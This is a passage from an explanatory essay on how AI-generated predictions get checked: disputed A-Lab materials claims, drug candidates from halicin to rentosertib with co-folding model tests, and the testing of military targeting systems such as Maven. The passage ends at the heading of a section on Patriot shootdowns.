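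### From a prediction to a claim

Systems that search for new crystals usually predict whether a compound is stable. A stable compound has less energy than any mixture of other substances that its atoms could form instead, so the prediction depends on the difference

$$\Delta E = E_{\text{compound}} - E_{\text{best competing mixture}}$$

A negative value means the compound should be stable. Suppose the elements A and B form a known compound AB, with an energy of −500 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom relative to the pure elements. A model proposes A₃B, with an energy of −270 meV per atom. Its four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of −250 meV per atom. So $\Delta E$ is −20 meV per atom, and A₃B looks stable.

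An error of 30 meV in the energy of A₃B could reverse that conclusion, and so could a compound that nobody thought to include. If A₂B exists and has an energy of −400, A₃B can break down into A₂B and pure A, which average −300. The most stable compounds and their mixtures form a boundary called the convex hull, and chemists look for candidates on or near it.

The energies usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* that projects such as Google DeepMind's GNoME use trained models to propose crystals and DFT to assess them. Physicists know the equations behind the DFT calculation, even though nobody may know why a network proposed a particular crystal.

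That calculation can still be wrong. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) looked up 31 compounds that appear in more than one of three large databases. For 14 of them, one database put the compound below the hull formed by its competitors and another put it above. The calculations also describe crystals at absolute zero, but chemists make many of these compounds at around 1,000 °C. Prein and colleagues point out that the Materials Project, one of the largest databases, lists 21 forms of silica very close to the hull, but cristobalite, a common real form, is not among them.

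Someone then has to make the compound. A failed attempt is weak evidence that the compound can't exist, because the reaction may be too slow, an ingredient may evaporate, or the sample may melt and cool into a glass.

If the furnace produces a powder, chemists usually identify it by X-ray diffraction. They shine X-rays on the powder and record how strongly it scatters them at each angle. The angles of the peaks depend on the distances between layers of atoms, and their heights depend largely on which atoms sit where. In Rietveld refinement, a chemist assumes a structure, has a computer calculate the pattern it would give, and adjusts the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match supports the assumed structure, but another structure, or a mixture of several known compounds, may match just as well.

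To claim a new material, the chemist must also show that nobody has made it before.

### When two elements share a site

The most common problem in this chain concerns sites, the positions for atoms that repeat throughout a crystal. In an ordered crystal, each kind of site holds one element, while in a disordered crystal, two or more elements share a site at random. About half of the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known crystals, have some disorder, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues. The databases of predictions contain ordered crystals, because a random arrangement is much harder to compute. Heat favours disorder, so a furnace may well produce a disordered version of the predicted crystal, which chemists may have known for decades.

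Sometimes X-rays settle the matter easily. The Materials Project predicts an ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, Mg₃NiO₄, which should give an extra peak at about 21 degrees. When the automated laboratory at the centre of the dispute tried to make it, the pattern had no such peak. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the sample was an ordinary random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The repeating unit of such a mixture has a width roughly on a straight line between those of the two pure oxides, which are 4.214 and 4.172 ångströms. The sample's width was 4.203, so the share of nickel, $x$, follows from

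$$4.214\,(1-x) + 4.172\,x = 4.203, \qquad x \approx 0.26$$

The recipe contained one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, or 0.25, so a random mixture explains the measurement very well.

Iron and cobalt are much harder to tell apart, because X-rays scatter from electrons and an iron atom has only one fewer than a cobalt atom. In two compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, an orderly arrangement of iron and cobalt would have added peaks to the X-ray pattern at most 0.04% as high as the strongest one. The ordered and disordered models fitted the data equally well. Neutrons scatter from nuclei and can often distinguish elements that X-rays confuse, but a neutron experiment needs a reactor or an accelerator.

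### What the A-Lab claimed

The laboratory whose results are disputed is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products by X-ray diffraction. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes choose the ingredients and temperatures. If no recipe yields a product that is more than half target compound, another algorithm suggests new recipes based on what went wrong.

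Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%). They had chosen targets on or very near the hull in the Materials Project and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. Only 37% of the 355 recipes worked, so a laboratory that tried each target once would have reported a much lower success rate.

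The A-Lab also used AI to decide whether it had succeeded. Two machine-learning models identified the compounds in each pattern, and a software agent then carried out the Rietveld refinement. The supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, as the corrected article is now called, says that the researchers trained this agent on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two others. The agent was rewarded for bringing the calculated pattern closer to the measured one in few steps, but not for checking whether a different set of compounds would explain the pattern equally well. The output check therefore relied on another opaque system, which its developers had barely tested on anything like the A-Lab's 58 targets.

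The A-Lab's machinery worked well, with mechanical and communication errors averaging about 3.9% over a year and a half and 2,455 samples. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that automated laboratories count actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. The A-Lab is a good example of why, because a robot can handle every crucible correctly while chemists remain unsure what the crucibles contain.

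### The finding that nothing was new

Leeman and colleagues examined the 41 compounds and two more that the Berkeley team had made with some human help. They concluded that none of the 43 was new. The Berkeley team itself had classed seven of them as partial successes, because the target made up less than half of the product. For the other 36, the critics recorded four kinds of error, and some compounds had more than one:

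| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits too poorly to prove anything | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the elements are ordered, although chemists already know a disordered version | 24 |
| The compound is as claimed, but the ICSD already lists it | 3 |

The barium compound Ba₂ZrSnO₆ illustrates the first error. The A-Lab's fit left several clear peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues explained all the obvious ones with two known barium compounds and two of the starting materials, which had not fully reacted.

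The third error was the most common. Robert Palgrave, one of the critics, told Chemistry World that two thirds of the predictions were "just ordered versions of compounds that were already known to be disordered". For example, five of the A-Lab's products were compounds of lead and antimony, each with a disordered version known since the 1980s.

The critics' evidence has limits. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed the patterns from published graphs, and they do not claim their fits are definitive. They also accept that different recipes might one day produce some of the ordered compounds. Their case is strongest where the predicted order would have produced an obvious peak and the peak is missing. Where the ordered and disordered patterns are almost identical, they can say only that the Berkeley team had not proved its claim. That is still a serious objection, because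 the team announced the discovery and so had to prove it.

### The correction

In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues withdrew part of the claim in *Author Correction*. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had mistakenly included it. They reanalysed the patterns of the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, upholding 36 and finding the other four inconclusive from X-rays alone. Independent reviewers assessed the new analysis. The 36 upheld compounds are not the same set as the 36 that the critics had tabulated. The success rate fell from 41 of 58 to 36 of 57, or 63%.

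Szymanski and colleagues also explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. In the 2023 article they did define their targets as new to the laboratory in this sense. But readers had good reason to take the article as a claim of discovery, because its title included the words "novel materials" and the team wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

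Nobody now defends the A-Lab's results as 41 discoveries, and the remaining dispute is partly about definitions. Di Gianluca and colleagues note that the corrected count treats partly disordered versions of a target as successes, while the critics would call them different materials. Because the two sides used different standards, two chemists could agree on where every atom is and still disagree about whether the A-Lab succeeded. An audit therefore needs to state its standard. A battery maker might accept either the target or a partly disordered version if it works, but someone testing the prediction needs to know which one formed.

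The two sides also disagree about the facts. The critics thought half of the fits they tabulated were too poor to show what was in the sample, while the Berkeley team and its reviewers believe most of the identifications were right. Both sides relied on the same kind of X-ray data. Neutron diffraction and chemical analysis of the samples would provide better evidence than interpreting the X-ray patterns a third time.

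### Has anyone made it before?

Novelty is harder to check when there are many predictions. GNoME predicted up to 2.2 million stable crystals. In 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions, without trying to make the compounds, and found little evidence of any that were at once new, credible and useful. Their criticism therefore casts more doubt on the claim of discovery than on the predicted energies. Leeman and colleagues looked at a small fraction of GNoME's predictions and noticed the same problem with atomic order that they had found in the A-Lab's targets.

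Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures intended to have properties that a user requests. One of its proposals was TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that chemists had already made a disordered form of it in 1971.

The Materials Project marks a compound as "theoretical" if it finds no match in the ICSD, but this label is a poor guide to novelty because the matching misses some compounds and the ICSD does not contain everything that chemists have published. Prein and colleagues used a language model with web access to look for earlier reports and had an expert review the candidates, but later found that many of their successes were not new. They had tried to make 24 compounds. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, so the team could not measure them. Seven of the other 16 contained the target, which is 44% of the samples measured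 and 29% of those attempted. In one of those seven, the target made up only 3.3% of the sample.

### Thirty-four predictions in an arc furnace

In November 2026 Di Gianluca and colleagues, most of them physicists at the University of Florida, published a stricter test. They counted a prediction as a success only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They selected 34 three-element compounds from the Materials Project and two similar databases, OQMD and Alexandria, all listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, then heated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week.

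| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
| An ordered structure that at least one database predicted to be stable | 6 |
| A different ordered structure with the right composition | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other substances | 11 |
| Something the team could not identify | 4 |

Three of the first six compounds, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, met the strict standard. GdPt₂Ge was a mixed result because it formed the structure that Alexandria predicts, not the one in OQMD, where the team had found it. The team had also unknowingly remade three known compounds. One of them, YSnCu, was already in the ICSD, although the Materials Project labelled it theoretical.

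Three new compounds out of 34 is a rate of about 9%. If the 34 were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 24%. The sample was not random, because the team chose compounds that suited its furnace and the elements it had in stock. Arc melting may also have lowered the rate, because a sample that cools quickly can keep the disorder it had when hot. In three of the ten disordered cases, the X-rays could not rule out the predicted order. The experiment tested the computed databases that AI screening draws on, not any one AI model, so it does not give an error rate for GNoME or MatterGen.

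The failures were related to how likely a compound's elements were to share a site, which the researchers estimated from the formula alone with a neural network. None of the 14 targets with an estimate above 50% formed as an ordered compound. Eleven targets had an estimate below 20%, lay below the hull in OQMD and passed a calculation of whether the atoms' vibrations would pull the structure apart. Eight of these eleven formed an ordered structure with the right composition, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers found this combination of rules by looking at the same 34 results, so the rules will probably do less well on new compounds. The network is also opaque, but it seems to have been useful even though it doesn't identify which elements will share a site.

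An earlier search did far better. As Di Gianluca and colleagues describe it, Gautier and colleagues tried to make 16 predicted compounds, and 15 formed in the predicted ordered structure at previously unreported compositions. They searched only one family, in which three elements combine in equal numbers and together contribute 18 outer electrons. Chemists have a good sense of which compounds in this family are stable. Gautier and colleagues also did their own calculations on the compounds competing with each target, and chose targets predicted to be stable by a wide margin. Their six purest products lay at least 130 meV per atom below the competing compounds in energy, about five times the typical margin of the eight compounds that formed in Florida.

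Careful calculation alone does not explain the difference. Another group took a similar approach to sulfides and selenides, in combinations of elements with no known three-element compounds, and none of its 15 candidates formed. Choosing a well-understood family probably mattered a great deal, but there were too few experiments to separate its effect from that of the wide margins.

### What the chemists were short of

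The critics found the mistakes by noticing missing peaks, trying other explanations of a pattern and reading old papers, without needing to look inside a neural network. In this field, people have to understand the measurement to check an individual result, but they don't have to understand the system that proposed it, much as those who judge opaque systems by their test results would expect.

A better explanation of the model probably would not have prevented the most common error either. If a network is trained on calculations that leave out disorder, even a faithful explanation of its output will describe a prediction about an ordered crystal. A one-sentence warning in the database's documentation would be more useful. Gautier's success suggests that understanding the chemistry helps more than understanding the network.

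Understanding the model could matter more when chemists decide what to test. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, testing 2.2 million predictions would take nearly 1,800 years, so almost none of them will ever be tested. Understanding what the network responds to might help chemists find good compounds that it has wrongly ranked near the bottom.

For the compounds that laboratories do make, expert attention is the tighter limit on checking. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that some of the A-Lab's own researchers have since built to help with this. The program tries many combinations of known compounds, carries out a Rietveld refinement on the promising ones, and lists every combination that fits the scan well, so that a chemist can see the rival explanations. On eight-minute scans of 20 mixtures of known powders, it identified every ingredient correctly,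 while a widely used commercial program made mistakes on two of the mixtures.

The researchers also tested Dara on 20 products of real reactions, which are messier. Dara accounted for all the peaks in 15 patterns, an expert in 16 and the commercial program in 7. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the expert's result was not independent, and accounting for every peak does not prove that an identification is right. Dara is not meant to determine which elements occupy which sites, and Fei and colleagues say a laboratory still needs an expert for that.

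## Drugs: checking proposed molecules by experiment and trial

A chemist who makes a proposed drug can usually confirm its structure more easily than the A-Lab's chemists could identify their powders. Finding out whether the molecule works as a medicine is harder. Developers need years of tests on cells, animals and people to establish that it reaches the right part of the body, acts on the disease and does little harm.

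### From a score to a patient

Most drug programmes start with a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. A model scores a library of existing molecules or generates new ones, and chemists make or buy some of those it ranks highest. They test these molecules in an assay, a standardised laboratory test that provides the first measurement independent of the model. Molecules that pass go on to animal tests and then to three phases of human trials.

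| Stage | What researchers measure | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assay | Whether the molecule blocks the protein, or stops bacteria growing in a dish | Whether it survives in a body and reaches its target |
| Animal study | Its effect on a similar disease in animals, and any damage to their organs | Whether people respond the same way |
| Phase 1 | Safety and blood levels, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers | Whether it helps patients |
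| Phase 2 | Side effects and early signs of benefit, in dozens to hundreds of patients | Whether a small benefit is real |
| Phase 3 | Benefit compared with a placebo or the usual treatment, in hundreds to thousands of patients | Very rare or long-delayed harm |

Each stage is an audit of the molecule. Developers run most of the tests themselves, so much of the independence an audit needs comes from randomly assigning patients to treatments, hiding who got which, and having regulators review the results.

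Most candidates fail. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, found that only 5% to 7% of the 3,453 antibiotics and candidates in a database going back to the 1920s had won approval. Success at one stage is also weak evidence of success at the next. Sardar, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, describe a language model that proposed 18 short proteins to kill bacteria. Seventeen worked in the laboratory, and two also reduced infections in mice. Proteins that work in a dish can fail in a body because enzymes break them down or salt weakens them. Sardar and colleagues add that researchers rarely publish their inactive candidates, so 17 out of 18 is probably higher than the field's usual success rate.

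None of these stages checks why the model chose a molecule. The model might choose one only because it resembles drugs in the training data, and the molecule might still treat the disease. That does no harm to patients who need the medicine, but the developer can't conclude from one success that the model will choose well next time, especially for a target with few known drugs to resemble.

### The molecules nobody tests

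The same stages provide no information about good molecules that the model ranked too low. To estimate how many the model missed, a laboratory has to test some of the molecules it rejected.

In 2020, Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained a neural network to predict which molecules stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, and ran it on a library of several thousand existing drugs and drug candidates. They tested 99 of the top-ranked molecules, and 51 worked. They also tested the 63 lowest-ranked molecules, and two worked. The network was clearly much better than chance. But two in 63 is about 3%, and if 3% of the thousands of untested molecules also worked, they would outnumber the 51 that the team found. With only 63 tests, the true rate for the lowest-ranked molecules could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 11%.

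A random sample of rejects would give a better estimate, because every rejected molecule would have the same chance of being tested. If $k$ of $m$ sampled rejects turn out to be active,

$$\text{missed molecules} \approx \frac{k}{m} \times \text{number rejected}$$

Suppose a laboratory rejects 12 million molecules and tests 3,000 of them at random. If 30 work, it has rejected about 120,000 that work. If none works, the $3/n$ bound is 0.1%, so it could still have missed up to 12,000. A small random sample from a huge library can therefore reveal that a model's ranking is badly wrong, but it can't show that the model missed almost nothing.

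The laboratory can learn more from the same number of tests by sampling some groups more heavily and weighting each result by the size of its group. If 100,000 molecules fall just below the cut-off, and 10 of 500 tested there are active, the laboratory has missed about 2,000 active molecules and should probably lower the cut-off. It should also sample from each chemical family. A network may rank a whole family near the bottom because the training data contained nothing like it, and a sample taken near the cut-off would miss that family.

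Testing rejected molecules also helps with training. If developers retrain a model only on results from the molecules it ranked highest, they correct many of its false positives but almost none of its false negatives.

All of this is practical only at the first stage, where a few hundred extra assays cost little. No ethics committee would let a company give volunteers a molecule picked at random, so nobody will find out how many rejected molecules would have worked in people.

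### Two antibiotics, one explanation

The most famous of Stokes's 51 hits was halicin, which chemists already knew as an inhibitor of a human enzyme. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics* reports that the researchers trained the network on 2,335 molecules, then selected candidates by predicted score, chemical structure and availability. Halicin cured or reduced infections in mice, including an infection with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists all the usual antibiotics. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*, halicin works by disrupting the difference in acidity across a bacterium's membrane. Researchers established this through experiments on bacteria, without having to explain why the network gave the molecule a high score.

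Felix Wong and colleagues, including Stokes's former supervisor James Collins, used explanations of their networks' predictions in their next search, published in *Nature* in December 2023. They tested whether 39,312 compounds stopped *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether the compounds harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million more compounds. They then looked for the chemical substructures behind the predicted activity, according to Nature's *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023).

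A search program removes parts of a molecule and has the network score what remains. It looks for a small connected substructure, called a rationale, that still gets a high score by itself. Many molecules can share a rationale, which makes it more useful to a chemist than a separate number for each atom. Wong and colleagues used rationales to sort promising compounds into possible new classes.

They tested 283 compounds and found that active ones were more common in these classes. One class killed drug-resistant *S. aureus* and reduced skin and thigh infections in mice. The Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* reports that this class selectively disrupts a gradient across the bacterial membrane, and that cells need this gradient to produce energy. Halicin appears to work similarly.

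The explanation added nothing to the proof that these compounds work, because the results in dishes and mice would be just as convincing if Wong and colleagues had picked the compounds at random. It also did not show how the compounds work. A rationale identifies the part of a molecule that raises the network's score, but only experiments could show what that part does to a bacterium.

The explanation probably helped the researchers decide what to test. If several compounds share a fragment, testing a few of them gives evidence about the rest, and chemists know which part to keep when they try to improve the drug. The higher success rate within the classes supports this, but chemists can also group molecules by shared structure without the network. A direct comparison would count the active compounds in three equal batches: one chosen by score alone, one by score and ordinary chemical grouping,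 and one by score and rationale.

A rationale can also be wrong in two ways. The fragment may affect the network's score but not the bacterium, which chemists can check by making the molecule without the fragment and testing it. Or the fragment may score highly on its own but contribute little to the whole molecule's score. Finding this second mistake requires tests on the network itself, such as training it on artificial data with a known binding rule.

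### Destroying the binding site

Chemists who want to improve a drug often need to know where it sits in its target. Co-folding models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein and the position of a small molecule bound to it at the same time. Researchers usually compare the predicted position with one measured by experiment. If $d_i$ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom $i$, the error is

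$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}$$

where RMSD stands for root-mean-square deviation and $N$ is the number of atoms in the small molecule. An error below 2 ångströms, slightly more than the length of a typical bond between two carbon atoms, usually counts as correct. On one standard test AlphaFold 3 got about 81% of positions right, while the best earlier program got 38%.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked whether such models respond to the forces that hold a drug in place. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. In three versions of the protein, they replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP. The first version used glycine, which has almost no side chain and leaves a hollow. The second used phenylalanine, which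 is bulky and fills the space. The third used replacements as unlike the originals as possible in size and polarity.

Masters and colleagues gave these altered proteins to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With glycine, all four models still placed ATP in its original position. With phenylalanine, two models kept ATP entirely inside the filled pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. They then altered 285 known complexes in the same three ways and ran them through AlphaFold 3 alone. In more than half of the cases it had first predicted correctly, AlphaFold 3 kept the drug in the same position. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, 42% to 52% still had the drug in its original position, compared with 78% when the site was intact.

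An ordinary benchmark can't expose this fault because it consists of real complexes, in which the drug does sit in the pocket. A model that has memorized where similar proteins hold similar molecules does as well as one that has learned the physics. Altering the pocket removes the physical reason for the drug to be there but leaves nearly everything the model could match to memorized examples. Masters and colleagues think the models' inputs are part of the cause. The models look up related proteins before making a prediction, and the search will probably return the same proteins after a few changes to the pocket.

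Nobody made the altered proteins and measured them, which weakens the test. Masters and colleagues relied instead on chemical reasoning and on computer simulations of how often ATP stays bound. In the simulations, ATP stayed in the intact CDK2 pocket 61% of the time and in the glycine version 42% of the time, so a model that leaves ATP in the glycine version may not be badly wrong. ATP never stayed in the filled or dissimilar pockets, so the case against the models is much stronger there.

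The simulations also cast some doubt on one of the few results in a model's favour. When the researchers added one methyl group to a sugar, Chai-1 moved the sugar out of its pocket, which they describe as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the sugar stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group added and 6% of the time with two.

Defenders of co-folding can argue that the models weren't trained for this test. Developers train them on complexes that exist, so the models learn where a molecule sits if it binds, but see few examples of molecules that don't bind. Lu and Huang (2026), in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling*, make a related point about confidence scores, which are calculated as if the interaction were real. They cite an analysis of 3,766 designed proteins that laboratories had tested for binding. Many with good scores did not bind,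 and physics-based calculations helped to separate the binders from the non-binders. The defence is reasonable for a chemist who already knows that a drug binds, but anyone who uses the same scores to choose which molecules to make has reason to be cautious.

### Is it memory or physics?

Later work has tested these models on real proteins. In *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026) tested Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz, on 253 complexes of G protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), a large group of drug targets. All the complexes came from families missing from the model's training data. The model's top-ranked prediction put the drug within 2.5 ångströms of the right position in only 37% of cases.

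But some of their results suggest the problem is more manageable than the tests with altered pockets imply. When Boltz's confidence in the fit between drug and protein was above 0.95 out of 1, the drug's predicted position was right more than 75% of the time. Some drugs bind outside a receptor's main pocket, and when Boltz wrongly put them in it, its confidence was consistently below 0.80. A chemist could use a low score as a reason to check further. The confidence scores may work better on these receptors than on CDK2 with a ruined pocket because real proteins are closer to the training data, so both studies could be right.

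Zhang and colleagues also found that similarity to the training data was a poor guide to whether a prediction would be right, which counts against the view that the models only memorize. Their comparison with the newer Boltz-2, however, suggests that memorization plays some part. Boltz-2 did better overall than the earlier version, but mostly on the 73 complexes that were in its larger training set. On the other 180, the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

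The researchers recommend correcting the predictions with physics-based software. In 84 cases Boltz had found roughly the right pocket but the wrong position, and in 45 of these the software's top five positions included a good one. Some of the researchers work for Schrödinger, which sells this software. The researchers also knew the right answer when they counted a success, whereas a chemist with a new target would have to choose among the five.

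One way to choose is to calculate how strongly a series of related molecules should bind in each position and compare the results with measurements. Zhang and colleagues found that the two can agree even when the position is wrong. In one series, Boltz had placed the drug back to front, yet the calculated strengths matched the experiments well. The molecules differed only near the middle, which the reversal had left in nearly the right place. Testing a second series of molecules that differ at the ends would make this mistake easier to catch.

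Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, sampled the full range of positions that Boltz-2 can predict, including very unlikely ones. For a cancer drug candidate bound to the protein MEK1, the model assigned a 92% probability to the position found by experiment and about 8% to a second one. In a physics calculation, nothing held the drug in the second position, so Hasyim concludes that this position is an artifact of the model, perhaps learned from the many MEK1 structures that contain ATP-like molecules.

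Boltz-2 seemed to respond sensibly in tests with another protein, p38α. It put one compound in the main pocket when that pocket was free. When Hasyim added a second drug that occupies the main pocket, the model moved the first compound to another pocket, where experiments have also found it. The model may have applied physics, or it may have reproduced these positions from its training data, which included them. Hasyim concludes that the model has learned some physics and memorised some structures. To distinguish the two, a laboratory could make some of the altered proteins and measure whether the drugs still bind.

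### Results in patients

A trial can show whether a molecule proposed by a model helps people, regardless of what the model has learned. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs, has gone further through development than most such molecules. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule. The molecule reduced scarring in animals, and a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people found it safe enough to continue testing. The company says it took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate for safety studies. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about such figures because the industry reports them itself.

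*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 2a trial with 71 patients. They were randomly assigned to one of three doses, with 18 patients each, or to a placebo, with 17, for 12 weeks. The trial was designed mainly to test safety, and its main measure was the share of patients with at least one adverse event during treatment. That share was similar in all four groups, and at the lowest dose it was 72% (13 of 18 patients).

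The result that attracted attention was a secondary one. Doctors measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the figures:

| Group | Average change in lung capacity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mg once a day | +98.4 mL | 10.9 to 185.9 mL |
| Placebo | −20.3 mL | −116.1 to 75.6 mL |

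The difference between the groups is about 119 mL, with a range of about −11 to 248 mL by a rough calculation that uses the intervals and treats the groups as independent. The drug may well have helped, but the trial was too small to rule out no benefit. These figures are also for the highest of three doses, and the best result among several groups is often partly due to luck. Quality-of-life measures were largely inconclusive, although patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing.

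Some reviews describe the result more favourably than these numbers justify. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* presents the 98.4 mL as the improvement over placebo, but it is the change within one group. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* notes that 98.4 mL exceeds the roughly 80 mL that doctors consider meaningful to a patient, but the confidence interval extends down to 10.9 mL. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from October 2026, still treats the drug's benefit as unconfirmed. The completed trial took place in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a second phase 2a trial, planned for 60 patients in the United States. Xu and colleagues want longer and larger trials, which would narrow the interval.

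Recursion's experience shows why trials are needed. The company used machine learning on images of cells to select an existing compound, REC-994, for a disease that causes leaky clusters of blood vessels in the brain. In a phase 2 trial with 62 patients, the drug met the main goal, which was safety, and some brain scans looked encouraging. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 because longer follow-up had not confirmed those early signs.

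The evidence for the psoriasis drug zasocitinib is much stronger. In a phase 2b trial with 259 patients, about two thirds of those on the two highest doses had their symptom score fall by at least 75% in 12 weeks, compared with 6% on placebo. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, announced that two phase 3 trials had also succeeded. It is debatable whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug, because its developers combined machine learning with Schrödinger's physics-based calculations.

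*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* argues that rentosertib's progress affirms the AI methods used to choose its target and improve the molecule. That progress is some evidence for the methods, but one drug isn't enough to estimate their success rate. Estimating it would require companies to register every candidate their models propose before testing it, and to report how many pass each stage. Researchers could then compare these pass rates with those of drugs found in other ways, for similar diseases and equally well-studied targets.

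## Weapons: what can be checked before, during and after a strike

A drug company can test its drug against a placebo, but an armed force can't repeat an air strike to see whether the first result was a fluke, and it often doesn't learn whom it hit. It can still check a lot, though how much depends partly on what its AI system does.

Some systems only nominate targets, and people then decide what to attack. These systems may search satellite images for rocket launchers, or combine phone records and informants' reports into a list of suspected fighters. After a nomination, people may have anything from seconds to years to look for other evidence. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets themselves once someone has activated them. The last human check usually comes before the weapon has detected a target, so nearly all the assurance has to come from earlier tests and from limits on where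 the weapon may operate.

The two are harder to tell apart if an officer approves every nomination within seconds. DiNapoli points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not rule this out.

### Tests before use

Testers on a range can measure a system's accuracy because they know what each object is. They can drive a tank, an ambulance and a school bus past the sensors in rain, dust and darkness, and count the mistakes. Air Force Times reports Pentagon figures, first published in 2024, for the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps American officers find targets and plan strikes. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are too old to describe Maven today, but they show that a system's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy in difficult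 conditions. An auditor would also want to know how often the system labels something civilian as military, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

It is harder to test whether a system identifies people correctly than whether it identifies vehicles correctly, because camera images cannot show that someone in ordinary clothes belongs to an armed group. Someone testing a system that identifies members from their phones and contacts would probably have to compare its answers with a list compiled by intelligence officers, and any mistakes on that list would become part of the standard used to judge the system.

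Testers can check planning software by planting errors in its data. They might take 1,000 records of military sites, replace 60 with outdated records of sites that are now schools, clinics or homes, and count how many of the 60 the software flags. If it flags them all, its miss rate is below about 5% by the $3/n$ rule. The test costs little and endangers nobody, but it covers only the kinds of change the testers thought of.

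Simulations can supply far more cases, but a simulated enemy does what its programmers expect. Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, warns that commercial AI is a poor guide to military AI because commercial AI depends on plentiful data and many chances to train, while wars are rare and information about them is unreliable. Lindsay also discusses the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated shield against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the project in 1985, partly because nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the first real attack.

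The enemy also adapts. Matviyuk told Air Force Times, in an interview about drones in Ukraine, that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. An enemy can also increase the share of a system's selections that are wrong without fooling it. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are military, and the system flags 90% of those and 1% of the civilian ones. It flags 90 military and 9 civilian vehicles, so about 9% of its selections are wrong. If the enemy then withdraws 80 of its vehicles, the system flags 18 military and 9 civilian vehicles. A third of its selections are now wrong, even though its error rates are the same as those measured on the test range.

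Test results are even less reliable if a weapon keeps learning after approval. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that certification shows only that a system met certain requirements at one point in time. An enemy could later use decoys or jamming to influence what the weapon learns. The weapon also needs feedback on whether each attack was right, but on a battlefield the only feedback may be that something was destroyed. If the weapon treats every destroyed object as a correct target, it will learn to repeat mistaken attacks.

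Armed forces can avoid this by freezing the model in the field and retesting it after each retraining, but the weapon could then not adapt within hours, which is the main reason to want a learning weapon.

### The Patriot shootdowns

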